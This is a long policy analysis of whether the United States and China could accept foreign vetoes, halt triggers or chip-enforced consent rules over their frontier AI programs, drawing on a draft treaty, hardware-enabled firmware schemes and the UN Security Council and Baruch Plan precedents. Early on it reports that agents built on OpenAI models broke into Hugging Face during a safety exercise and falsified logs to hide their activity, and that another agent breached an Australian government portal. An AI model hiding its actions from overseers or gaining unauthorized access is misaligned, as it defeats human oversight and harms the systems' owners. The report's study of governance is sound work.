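# Whether major powers would accept foreign vetoes over their frontier AI programs

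## What a foreign veto over an AI program would be

A foreign veto over an AI program is the power of another state, or of a body in which that state votes, to stop part of a country's work on its most capable AI models. A country's frontier AI program includes all development of these "frontier" models, whether by companies or the state. As of November 2026, no foreign government holds such a power over the American or Chinese program. Some draft treaties and AI chip designs would create one, but it is unclear whether the United States and China could accept it.

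### Why anyone proposes it

A frontier model gets its abilities from a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The model can then cause harm outside the country where it was trained. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites two recent cases involving autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case is more relevant here because the Australian government has no authority over how an American company trains its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described a worse possibility to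 VOA, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A government that fears such accidents can halt its own laboratories, but its rival's would carry on, so it would still face the danger from abroad and might lose its position as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned along these lines in November, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. So neither government has much reason to stop first. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile called for "pacing the frontier" to manage global risks, as ThePrint reported in September.

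A foreign veto is meant for cases where two governments disagree about when a run has become too dangerous. If they always agreed, a mutual promise to stop would be enough. A veto leads to a binding stop, which is a halt that law or hardware forces a state to carry out even though it thinks the halt is a mistake.

### Three forms, and one American training run

The word "veto" covers at least three different rights, and they can have opposite effects.

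A halt trigger is the right to order a binding halt. One state may hold it alone, or several may have to use it together. A blocking veto is the right to prevent a collective decision, including a decision to halt. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold this kind of veto. A consent requirement allows work to continue only while other states keep approving it, so either refusal or silence stops the work.

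Suppose an American company begins a 120-day training run in Texas. On day 40, the Chinese government concludes that the finished model will be able to break into the controls of China's power grid and wants the run stopped. The US government has looked at the same evidence and thinks the fear is groundless.

If China can trigger a halt on its own, it sends a notice and the run stops on day 40. The United States can dispute the reasons, but its chips sit idle during the dispute. If the treaty requires three of five states to act together, China must find two partners, and whether it can depends on who the other members are.

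A blocking veto gives China much less. The American run continues unless a council of states votes to halt it. If China proposes a halt, the United States vetoes it, and the run finishes on day 120. But if the treaty instead forbids large runs until the council approves them, China can keep the run from starting by voting against approval, and the blocking veto works as a consent requirement.

Under a true consent requirement with 30-day approvals, China can stop the run by not signing a new approval. The approval it signed on day 30 lapses on day 60, and the run then stops. China does not have to send a notice, win a vote or give a reason.

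Now suppose the run is Chinese and the United States objects. Where each government holds the right alone, Washington can also stop its rival's run, either by giving notice on day 40 or by staying silent until day 60, depending on the rule. Under a joint trigger, the government with more friends among the members can stop its rival's runs and keep its own from being stopped. With a blocking veto over halts, Beijing votes no and its run continues. If both governments hold blocking vetoes, the council can halt neither program without the consent of that program's own government, though it could still restrain a third country. A proposal that offers the great powers "a veto" may therefore be offering them immunity from a halt rather than the power to impose one.

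### What a stop would cover, how long it would last, and who would carry it out

The narrowest kind of stop covers only training runs above a limit on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Outsiders can roughly estimate a run's compute from the number of chips and the electricity they draw. But developers also improve their models through better methods and many smaller runs, which the limit does not cover. A stop on all frontier research would cover them, but it would need far more intrusive checks, because a small experiment looks much like ordinary computing. A stop on deployment allows training but forbids the release or use of a finished model.

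The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the wording matters. The agents were running in a safety exercise on models that already existed, so neither a limit on new training runs nor a ban on public release would have covered them. A stop would have had to include a company's internal testing to cover the incident.

A stop could last for a fixed term, until the model passes an agreed test, or until the states decide together to lift it. In the example, a 60-day stop that begins on day 40 moves the end of the run from day 120 to day 180. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually resume an interrupted run, and they mainly lose time and the use of their hardware. Who has to act to end the stop matters more. If the stop expires unless the members renew it, the objecting state has to keep making its case. If it continues until a council votes to lift it, any member with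 a blocking veto can prolong it indefinitely, using the same right that could have prevented the stop on day 40.

In the simpler arrangement for carrying out a veto, the treaty requires a government to stop its own laboratories. If China gave notice of a veto, an American official would order the company to shut down the training run. The official would need a domestic law authorizing the order, the company could challenge it in court, and the President could decide to ignore the treaty and accept the diplomatic consequences. The United States would then be violating the treaty, but it would still be physically able to continue the run.

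Chip-based designs aim to remove that ability. Rules built into the chips would block large training jobs unless certain states, which this report calls approvers, supplied fresh cryptographic signatures. A government that wanted to defy the stop would have to defeat its own hardware's security or replace the hardware. When communication breaks down or a dispute drags on, chips that need a signature stop working, whereas a stop that depends on a government's order tends not to happen. A consent requirement that chips enforce is therefore the strongest form of foreign veto, and a halt trigger that relies on the target government's own order is much weaker than its written terms suggest.

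### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by the end of November 2026

In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Nothing they are known to have agreed that year lets either one stop the other's program in any of the three forms.

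American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed out that more than two years passed after the Geneva round without official AI talks. A foreign veto would have to last through changes of administration, and in this case even talks did not.

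President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), covers developing the technology and improving its governance, but includes no limits on either country's AI program.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) They also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. China's Foreign Ministry listed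 the same two items in an eight-point consensus and said that it respected the American choice of words, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In the talks, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two sides could jointly prevent its misuse, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

The incident channel is the most concrete of these steps, but even if it worked perfectly, it would only carry messages. If Beijing used it to object to the run in Texas, Washington would still decide alone what to do. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought a likely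 case would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' existing forum on military safety at sea, so that communication is in place before a crisis.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out Washington's aims for the next round. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods might one day help two governments agree that a model is dangerous, but they would not give either government a say over the other's releases.

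Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain always under human control. The United States had not yet published its own account when a Bloomberg report, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, appeared in The Straits Times the next day. Reports of the meeting describe a conversation between the leaders, and it is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the AI dialogue that month.

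Some press reports went further and announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports him saying that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they "didn't get into the definition". No official text from either government is known to support the phrase. Until one appears, it is a remark about a shared interest and cannot count as a commitment, let alone as consent to a foreign veto.

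The military understanding is better sourced but not much more detailed. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed eight days later that neither side had explained how this would work. As Bessent described it, the understanding concerns the use of finished systems in war, so each government could honour it fully and still train whatever models it liked.

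On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two presidents also agreed to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, none of which concerns AI. One calls the principle of state consent "of paramount importance", in a passage directed at the International Criminal Court and similar bodies. That passage is about courts and the immunity of officials, so it settles nothing about AI, and a state that signed a treaty with a halt trigger would in a sense have consented in advance. Still, the wording gives some reason to doubt that these governments would give an outside body power over a national program.

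Washington was meanwhile using export controls to put pressure on the Chinese program. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such controls can slow a rival's program by withholding hardware, but they don't let Washington order a halt to a run on chips that China already owns or makes itself. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips that American licences allow it to buy, because it was trying to build its own chips.

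## Who could trigger a halt under the proposals made so far

Researchers have worked out in some detail how a foreign veto could work. One group has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would govern. Another has designed rules that are built into AI chips and need foreign signatures to stay valid. Both designs depend heavily on what happens by default when the parties can't agree.

### A treaty with two governing members

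Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research non-profit, set out a complete draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until it can be built safely. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council governing the treaty. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips, monitor training runs and propose changes to the rules.

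The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, requires advance approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A tighter limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit as of mid-2025. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The draft would ban a frontier run like the one in Texas, and its Chinese equivalent, from the start.

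The council acts only by consensus, so with two members both must agree. Each member may also veto decisions of the technical body. Because the ban is already in force when the council first meets, these vetoes can prolong a halt, unlike blocking vetoes that shield a country from one. If American officials later concluded that a run of 10^25 operations would be safe, they would need China's vote to raise the limit. The technical body could instead grant an exemption, but China could veto it. Either power can therefore keep the other's frontier program stopped for as long as it likes by refusing to change the rules, though its own program would stay stopped too.

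Between the two limits, each power can block the other's training runs more directly. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either may refuse or demand changes. The article sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to give reasons. The other member cannot veto a refusal, because it comes from a national inspector and not from the technical body. The same rule covers every country that joins. A French company would need both inspectors' signatures, although France would have no seat on the council unless the existing members admitted it.

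The inspectors lose much of this power once training begins. Suppose the Texas run were smaller, at 5 × 10^23 operations, and the Chinese inspector had approved it. If Beijing changed its mind on day 40, the article would give it no right to withdraw the signature. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring turned up worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the United States could veto that order. If Washington let the pause take effect, the technical body would also decide when the run could resume, and on a literal reading China could veto that decision. American officials would therefore have good reason to veto a pause, even if they might otherwise have accepted a week's delay to look at the evidence.

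The Director-General has one emergency power that might stop a run over its own government's objections. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General may change the compute limits immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. Lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 would make the smaller Texas run illegal for those 30 days. It is unclear whether Washington could veto the change during that time. The paragraph on emergency changes mentions the veto only for the period after the 30 days, but a general clause lets each member veto the technical body's decisions. Washington could not remove the Director-General alone, because removal requires a council decision.

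AI could become more capable even while the members were deadlocked over the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations two years into the treaty would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 at the start. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this, but its drafters think some progress might continue anyway. Either member could then block a lasting cut in the limits, so a government that wants stricter rules needs its rival's agreement as much as one that wants looser rules.

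A government could also ignore the inspectors and start the run. The draft relies on each country to enforce the limits on its own companies. The council again needs consensus to order a short-notice inspection or find that a country broke the treaty, and the articles make no exception for an accused member, so the United States could vote against an inspection of its own data centre. China's remaining option would be Article XII, which allows a single state to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence of a prohibited run. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. An attack of this kind is the only way a single state could physically stop a run already under way. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action. Scher and colleagues write this into the draft openly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence.

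Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them, because an amendment takes effect once the council agrees. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

The draft allows for equipment to switch chips off remotely, but the council would control it and cannot act against one of its own members. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger measures that they left out of the text. In one, American and Chinese officials would install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so either country could permanently shut off the other's chips. In the other, every new chip would need continuing approval from several countries to operate.

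### Chip rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie (2025) examined a system of continuing approvals at length in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that could check what the chip is computing and refuse a job. This processor's firmware (its built-in software) would contain rules such as a ban on training above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The chip would accept new firmware only if the approvers, in this case major states or blocs, had signed it.

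In the basic version, all approvers must sign each update, which expires after a limited time, such as three months, measured by a clock on the chip. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the chip either locks or falls back to a stricter baseline set of rules. To keep one approver from shutting everything down, a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the old rules.

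The expiry date forces everyone to move to the current version. Firmware has bugs, and a state that could put off an update might wait until its rivals had installed new restrictions and then be the only one still able to break them. The expiry date also means an approver can trigger a halt by not signing. If rules lasted forever, a refusal to sign would merely preserve the existing ones, and the Texas run would go on. When rules expire, the same refusal leaves the chips without valid rules at the end of the period, and the run stops unless enough other approvers can extend the old ones.

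An update's lifetime determines how soon a refusal to sign the next one stops a run. If the chips in Texas received a three-month update on day 1, and China announces on day 40 that it will not sign another, the run continues until about day 90. With one-month updates, which Aarne and Petrie suggest for the first versions, it would stop by about day 60. Shorter lifetimes let the objector stop a run sooner, but they also create more renewal dates on which an unrelated dispute could shut the chips down.

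A refusal to sign the update would also affect chips everywhere. If China refused, Chinese chips would lock along with American ones, and hospitals or banks could lose AI services that have nothing to do with the dispute. Because a country that refused would also harm itself, it would probably be less tempted to misuse the threat. That restraint disappears if an approver has secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable only its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie think the fear of such a one-sided failure could make enforceable chip rules unacceptable to many important states.

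They also question whether veto power is a problem at all, in a passage headed "Embracing Veto Power" that follows their proposal to work around it with extensions. Frontier development could affect everyone, and possibly humanity's survival, so one could argue that it should proceed only while every major party consents. They think this would be more workable if designers could separate research chips from the chips that run finished models. A refusal would then stop new training, but the chips running finished models would fall back to baseline rules that allowed existing services and barred research, which would avoid much of the collateral damage.

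Baseline rules are hard to build, however, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the hardware could include them. They also write that major states would probably refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even with baseline rules to fall back on. This counts heavily against accepting the veto, since an approver that kept refusing would shut them out. Shared danger may justify giving other states a say, but a government with a strong AI industry would still need its own reason to give them that power.

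Designers could remove the trigger by making updates voluntary. Owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could only loosen over time. Aarne and Petrie think this could be useful if the initial rules are very strict, but nobody could force owners to install a security fix.

All of this also depends on hardware that rival governments would trust, which does not exist yet. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought two to five more years of development was a reasonable estimate and knew of no significant recent progress. The rules are also hard to write, because a chip has access only to the computation, which often doesn't reveal what someone will do with the result. Until new chips replaced most of the old ones, a country with a large stock of ordinary chips could keep training on those after the rules lapsed.

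### How many refusals it takes

Approvers could vote on new rules instead of requiring unanimity. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, opponents need n − k + 1 votes to block it, since that leaves at most k − 1 in favor. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. Under unanimity, where k equals n, their formula gives zero, but blocking a rule takes one opponent.

With five approvers and k = 4, any two approvers can block new rules. Suppose China and three other approvers want to ban large training runs, and the United States does not. The ban passes with four votes, and American chips must adopt it when the old rules expire. If one of the three is a US ally, such as Japan, and votes with the United States, the ban gets only three votes and fails.

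Blocking the ban is not enough to keep the American chips running, though, because the old rules are still due to expire. If an extension takes a majority, it needs three signatures, and the United States and Japan have only two. The three supporters of the ban can decline to extend, which would lock all the chips and stop large training runs more thoroughly than the ban would have. They might back down, since their own chips would lock too. Still, under these rules a government needs two allies to be sure of protecting its program, but only one to defeat a new restriction.

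The same arithmetic applies to extensions, so if extending the old rules takes m of n signatures, n − m + 1 refusals let them lapse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three approvers, a majority of whom can extend the rules. Any two of them can then threaten to let the chips lock unless the third meets their demands. If China refuses alone, it blocks the new rules, but the United States and the third approver can keep extending the old ones.

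If the United States and China are the only approvers, letting a majority extend the rules gives no protection against one obstructive government. A majority of two is two, so both must sign, and either can let the rules lapse. If one signature were enough, each country could keep its chips running whatever the other thought. Cheating would also be easier, because a state could publicly sign a strict new update and secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which version they run, but a government might claim to have lost the ones that don't report. Two equal approvers allow no threshold between one signature and two, so guarding against one obstructive government while keeping some power to halt would require a third approver. Both governments would then worry about whose side that approver was on.

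States could also hold unequal numbers of votes. For example, the United States and China could each hold four of ten votes, with the other states sharing two and seven needed to pass a rule. Either power could then veto a rule alone, because the remaining six votes would not be enough to pass it. The two powers together could pass any rule, and the other states' votes would never change a result.

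Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for such a veto, because without one, other states could vote to throttle the chips they use or force them to share their technology. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, as a check on a country that is becoming too powerful. They suggest that states might agree to that if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be in the minority. However, the United States and China can probably each guess fairly well whether they would be.

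### Licences and certificates

A licence is a signed permission for a particular chip to keep operating. Unlike a general firmware update, it can target one country or one data centre. Its effect depends on how many states must sign. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a licence from only one of several major states, so that a chip is disabled only if all of them refuse. If the United States belongs to the group, it can license every chip in Texas even if China refuses, and China can do the same for its own chips. In practice the group could stop only countries outside it, and only if no member was willing to sign. Its members would have protection close to that of the permanent members of the Security Council.

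The licensing idea that Scher and colleagues mention works the other way round. A chip needs approval from several parties, and if these include both the United States and China, either can disable it by refusing. The hardware could be much the same in both cases, so a negotiator would have to check how many signatures the licence required to know whether it protected a country's program from a foreign veto or exposed it to one.

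Unlike the other two, a kill switch works only when someone uses it, so the chips would keep running if communication broke down. But the switch that Scher and colleagues describe permanently disables the chips, so nobody could undo a mistake made in a crisis.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a looser system in which each government would regulate its own frontier companies and might eventually require them to get its approval before a large training run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor these national systems. Under a linked agreement, a country without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips.

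Under this plan, only an American regulator could halt the Texas run. The agency could act only by restricting the future supply of chips. A country that lost its certificate would keep the chips it had already bought, so the pressure would build over years as those chips aged and frontier runs grew. Belfield relies on many steps in the supply chain having only one to three companies. China would be less exposed if it made more of its own chips, which Bessent said it was trying to do. The United States is more exposed than it may appear, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors for AI chips, as Scher and colleagues note. But it is hard to imagine Taiwan withholding chips from the United States.

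Some proposed agreements have no foreign halt trigger. In one that Aarne and Petrie describe, chips would only report their activity, and other governments would respond to a violation with sanctions or by ceasing to observe the limits themselves. In their simple model of an AI race, this would probably be more stable than having the chips enforce the rules.

### What each rule does in a dispute

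The table covers a dispute in which the United States or China wants to stop a run on the other's territory. Wherever it mentions approvers or licensing states, they include both countries.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the run | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, run above 10^24 operations | The treaty bans it, and either power can refuse to lift the ban | The ban stays |
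| Draft treaty, run between 10^22 and 10^24, before it starts | Either power's inspector | The run does not start |
| Draft treaty, the same run once under way | The technical body, unless either power vetoes its order | The run continues |
| Kill switches in each other's clusters | Either power | The run continues until one of them uses its switch |
| Chip rules, all approvers sign, no extension | Any one approver, by letting the rules expire for everyone | Chips lock or fall back to baseline rules |
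| Chip rules, all of three approvers sign, two can extend | Any two approvers | One refusal leaves the old rules in place; two let them lapse |
| Chip rules, the United States and China as sole approvers, majority extension | Either power | Chips lock or fall back to baseline rules |
| Chip rules, four of five votes pass a rule, three extend | Four approvers by passing a ban, or three by refusing to extend | The old rules lapse unless three approvers extend them |
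| Licences that any one of several states can issue | Only all the licensing states together, including the one where the run takes place | The run continues |
| Agency that certifies national systems | Only the government of the country where the run takes place | The run continues, but a country without a certificate cannot import more chips |

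## The Security Council veto as a model

In some of the licensing schemes, no one could halt a state that issues licences without its agreement. The UN Security Council works in much the same way, as each of its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5), can veto its decisions. This veto protects the P5 from binding action by others, whereas a foreign veto over AI would expose them to it. The Council's veto is therefore not a ready-made model for an AI treaty that includes foreign vetoes, even though Washington and Beijing have lived with it for decades.

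### How the rule works

The Council has five permanent members and ten elected by the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. Article 27 of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, gives each Council member one vote. Its current text, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, requires nine votes for a procedural decision. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member can defeat a proposal that the other fourteen support. It takes seven elected members to defeat a proposal, because that leaves at most eight votes in favour.

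In practice, the Council does not count a permanent member's abstention or absence as a veto, although the phrase "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. A permanent member can therefore let a decision pass without endorsing it. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement and leads to recommendations. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorize military force, so a permanent member may veto binding measures aimed at itself.

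The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so a permanent member can't use it to keep the Council from discussing its conduct. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early practice, lists the agenda, adjournments and the conduct of business among the matters that members treated as procedural without objection. In July 1946 the Council invited Canada to take part in a discussion of atomic energy, although the Soviet Union voted against the invitation. In 1950 it invited a representative of the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's seat, although two permanent members voted against doing so.

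Members sometimes disagree about whether a matter is procedural. A permanent member could veto the decision to treat it as procedural and then veto the proposal itself, known as the double veto. The permanent members later agreed informally to avoid this, and none has done it since 1959.

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can legally require a state to stop an activity. Under Article 108, amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so a permanent member cannot lose its veto unless it agrees.

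### Why the great powers insisted on it

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted plans for the UN in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. The Soviet delegation wanted a veto that could prevent even discussion of an issue. The British thought no state should be able to veto a resolution on a dispute it was party to. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise, the Yalta formula. It let permanent members veto the Council's actions but not its discussions, and it required parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement.

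Smaller states challenged the formula that spring at the San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the final Charter. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's delegation to its government, reported that New Zealand had called the formula far from clear and had asked the conference's four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain's delegate, Alexander Cadogan, replied, giving his personal opinion that a veto could not block an inquiry into a dispute.

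In early June the four sponsors issued a joint answer that conceded less to the smaller states than Cadogan had. In their statement, which the United Nations study reprints, they argued that even an order to investigate could begin a "chain of events" ending in military enforcement, so the veto would apply from the investigation onward. They also denied claiming a new right, since every member of the League of Nations' council, permanent or not, had held a veto over substantive decisions, and under the new rule the elected members would each lose theirs.

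Their main reason was that a Council decision could oblige them to act. They thought no one could expect a permanent member to take on that obligation "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". A great power without a veto might have to fight in a war it opposed, even if the Council never acted against it.

American officials had looked for a way to let the Council override a permanent member. According to a history quoted in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, they gave up because the administration would not let others order American forces into an unknown future war. They also doubted that Congress would give so much authority to an untried organization. The Senate had refused in 1919 and 1920 to approve the treaty that would have brought the United States into the League of Nations. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, later wrote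 that the Senate would not have approved any arrangement without the veto.

The Senate approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The veto probably helped, but it cannot have been enough, since the United States would also have had a veto in the League of Nations.

The smaller states accepted the veto because the alternative was no Charter. Tom Connally, a senator on the American delegation, tore up a copy during a speech and told them they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto.

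### An order to halt each country's run

Suppose China brings the 120-day run in Texas to the Council on day 40. If nine members want to discuss it, the United States cannot keep it off the agenda, and China gets a public hearing.

China then asks the Council to send investigators to the data centre. On the sponsors' reading of the Charter, the United States can veto this too. China could argue that both countries must abstain because they are parties to a dispute. But the Council has no clear test for when that duty applies and has enforced it inconsistently. Even if both abstained, Britain, France or Russia could veto the investigation.

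Finally, China proposes a binding order under Chapter VII to stop the run. Fourteen members vote for it and the United States votes against, so the order fails. The General Assembly could pass a non-binding resolution recommending a halt.

An American proposal to halt a Chinese run would fail in the same way, no matter how strong the evidence was or how many other governments feared the model.

The Council could halt a permanent member's program only if that member voted for the order or abstained. An abstention might suit a government that privately wanted a pause but did not want to endorse one at home. For example, the United States and China could both abstain on a resolution that stopped large training runs everywhere, and Article 25 would then oblige both to obey it.

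Either country could later veto a decision to lift the halt, so a government that wanted to keep its protection would have to insist on a fixed term from the start. (The snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reverses the veto's effect in a similar way.)

### The American plan for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its Security Council veto on matters of atomic energy. That January the General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada, to propose a system of international control.

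The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Their report proposed that an international authority own and operate the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, but it included no penalties. Wu writes that the board thought a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough weapons to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that time to respond, probably by going to war.

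Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, thought such a system gave little more than a warning, and he wanted automatic punishment. Both Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups opposed this because they thought it unworkable in the political circumstances, but Truman sided with Baruch.

Baruch presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority to control uranium and thorium supplies. It would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do other atomic research, run research reactors and, to some extent, generate power, but only under its licence. They would therefore have needed the Authority's consent for this work, much as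 the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors' signatures.

Control was to be this broad because peaceful and military work overlapped. The commission's scientists found that most steps toward peaceful atomic energy were also steps toward a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the plan's lessons for later technologies such as AI, notes that many early proposals started from this dual nature. AI chips present a similar difficulty, since the same hardware can train a model for medicine or for cyberattacks. Baruch proposed making the Authority the only lawful operator of dangerous plants, so that inspectors would know at once that something was wrong if anyone else ran one.

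In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch gave no dates, but said the country would do this in stages, and only after the control system was working and the members had agreed on punishments.

He named five offences that should be punished swiftly, including possessing a bomb, seizing the Authority's property and operating a dangerous project without a licence. Under the Charter, any permanent member could veto penalties against itself. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy alone, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be little time for debate, because he estimated that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Texas run would leave even less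 time, since only 80 days remain when China objects.

In a memorandum that Wu summarises, the Americans proposed that the Security Council decide how to respond to a serious violation, with no member able to veto the response. They argued that this did not harm the principle of great-power agreement, because each state would have freely accepted the exception when it signed the treaty. They also suggested widening the meaning of "armed attack" in the Charter's self-defence article to include some preparations for an atomic attack. States could then have used force before any bomb fell, much as the "Protective Actions" in Scher and colleagues' draft would let them attack AI hardware.

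### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a different order of steps. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators, while a committee studied ways of checking compliance. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to destroy them before an inspection system existed.

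Gromyko also rejected the change in voting. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes him as saying, "The veto should be retained in any circumstances." In July he told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory and hand control of its uranium to the Authority, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Under the plan that the commission's majority endorsed, the commission would decide when each stage was complete.

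The commission approved its report at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its recommendations largely followed the American plan, including the exception to the veto.

Moscow could also tell from the vote what would probably happen without a veto. The ten supporters were Canada and nine of the eleven states then on the Security Council, where seven votes were enough for a decision. If those nine voted together again, they could order sanctions against the Soviet Union with two votes to spare. The United States would lose its veto too, but it had little reason to expect to need it, because it was hard to see where seven votes against it would come from.

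Gromyko expanded on the Soviet objections in the Security Council on 14 February 1947. According to the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he said the American proposals came from a wish to give one country a monopoly on atomic energy production. He also complained that removing the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators.

Gromyko agreed that the Council should punish violators but insisted that it do so under the Charter's normal voting rule. He called the claim that a veto could obstruct this "absolutely groundless". This was the weakest part of his case, because the normal rule would have let the Soviet Union veto any sanctions against itself, and he proposed nothing to prevent that.

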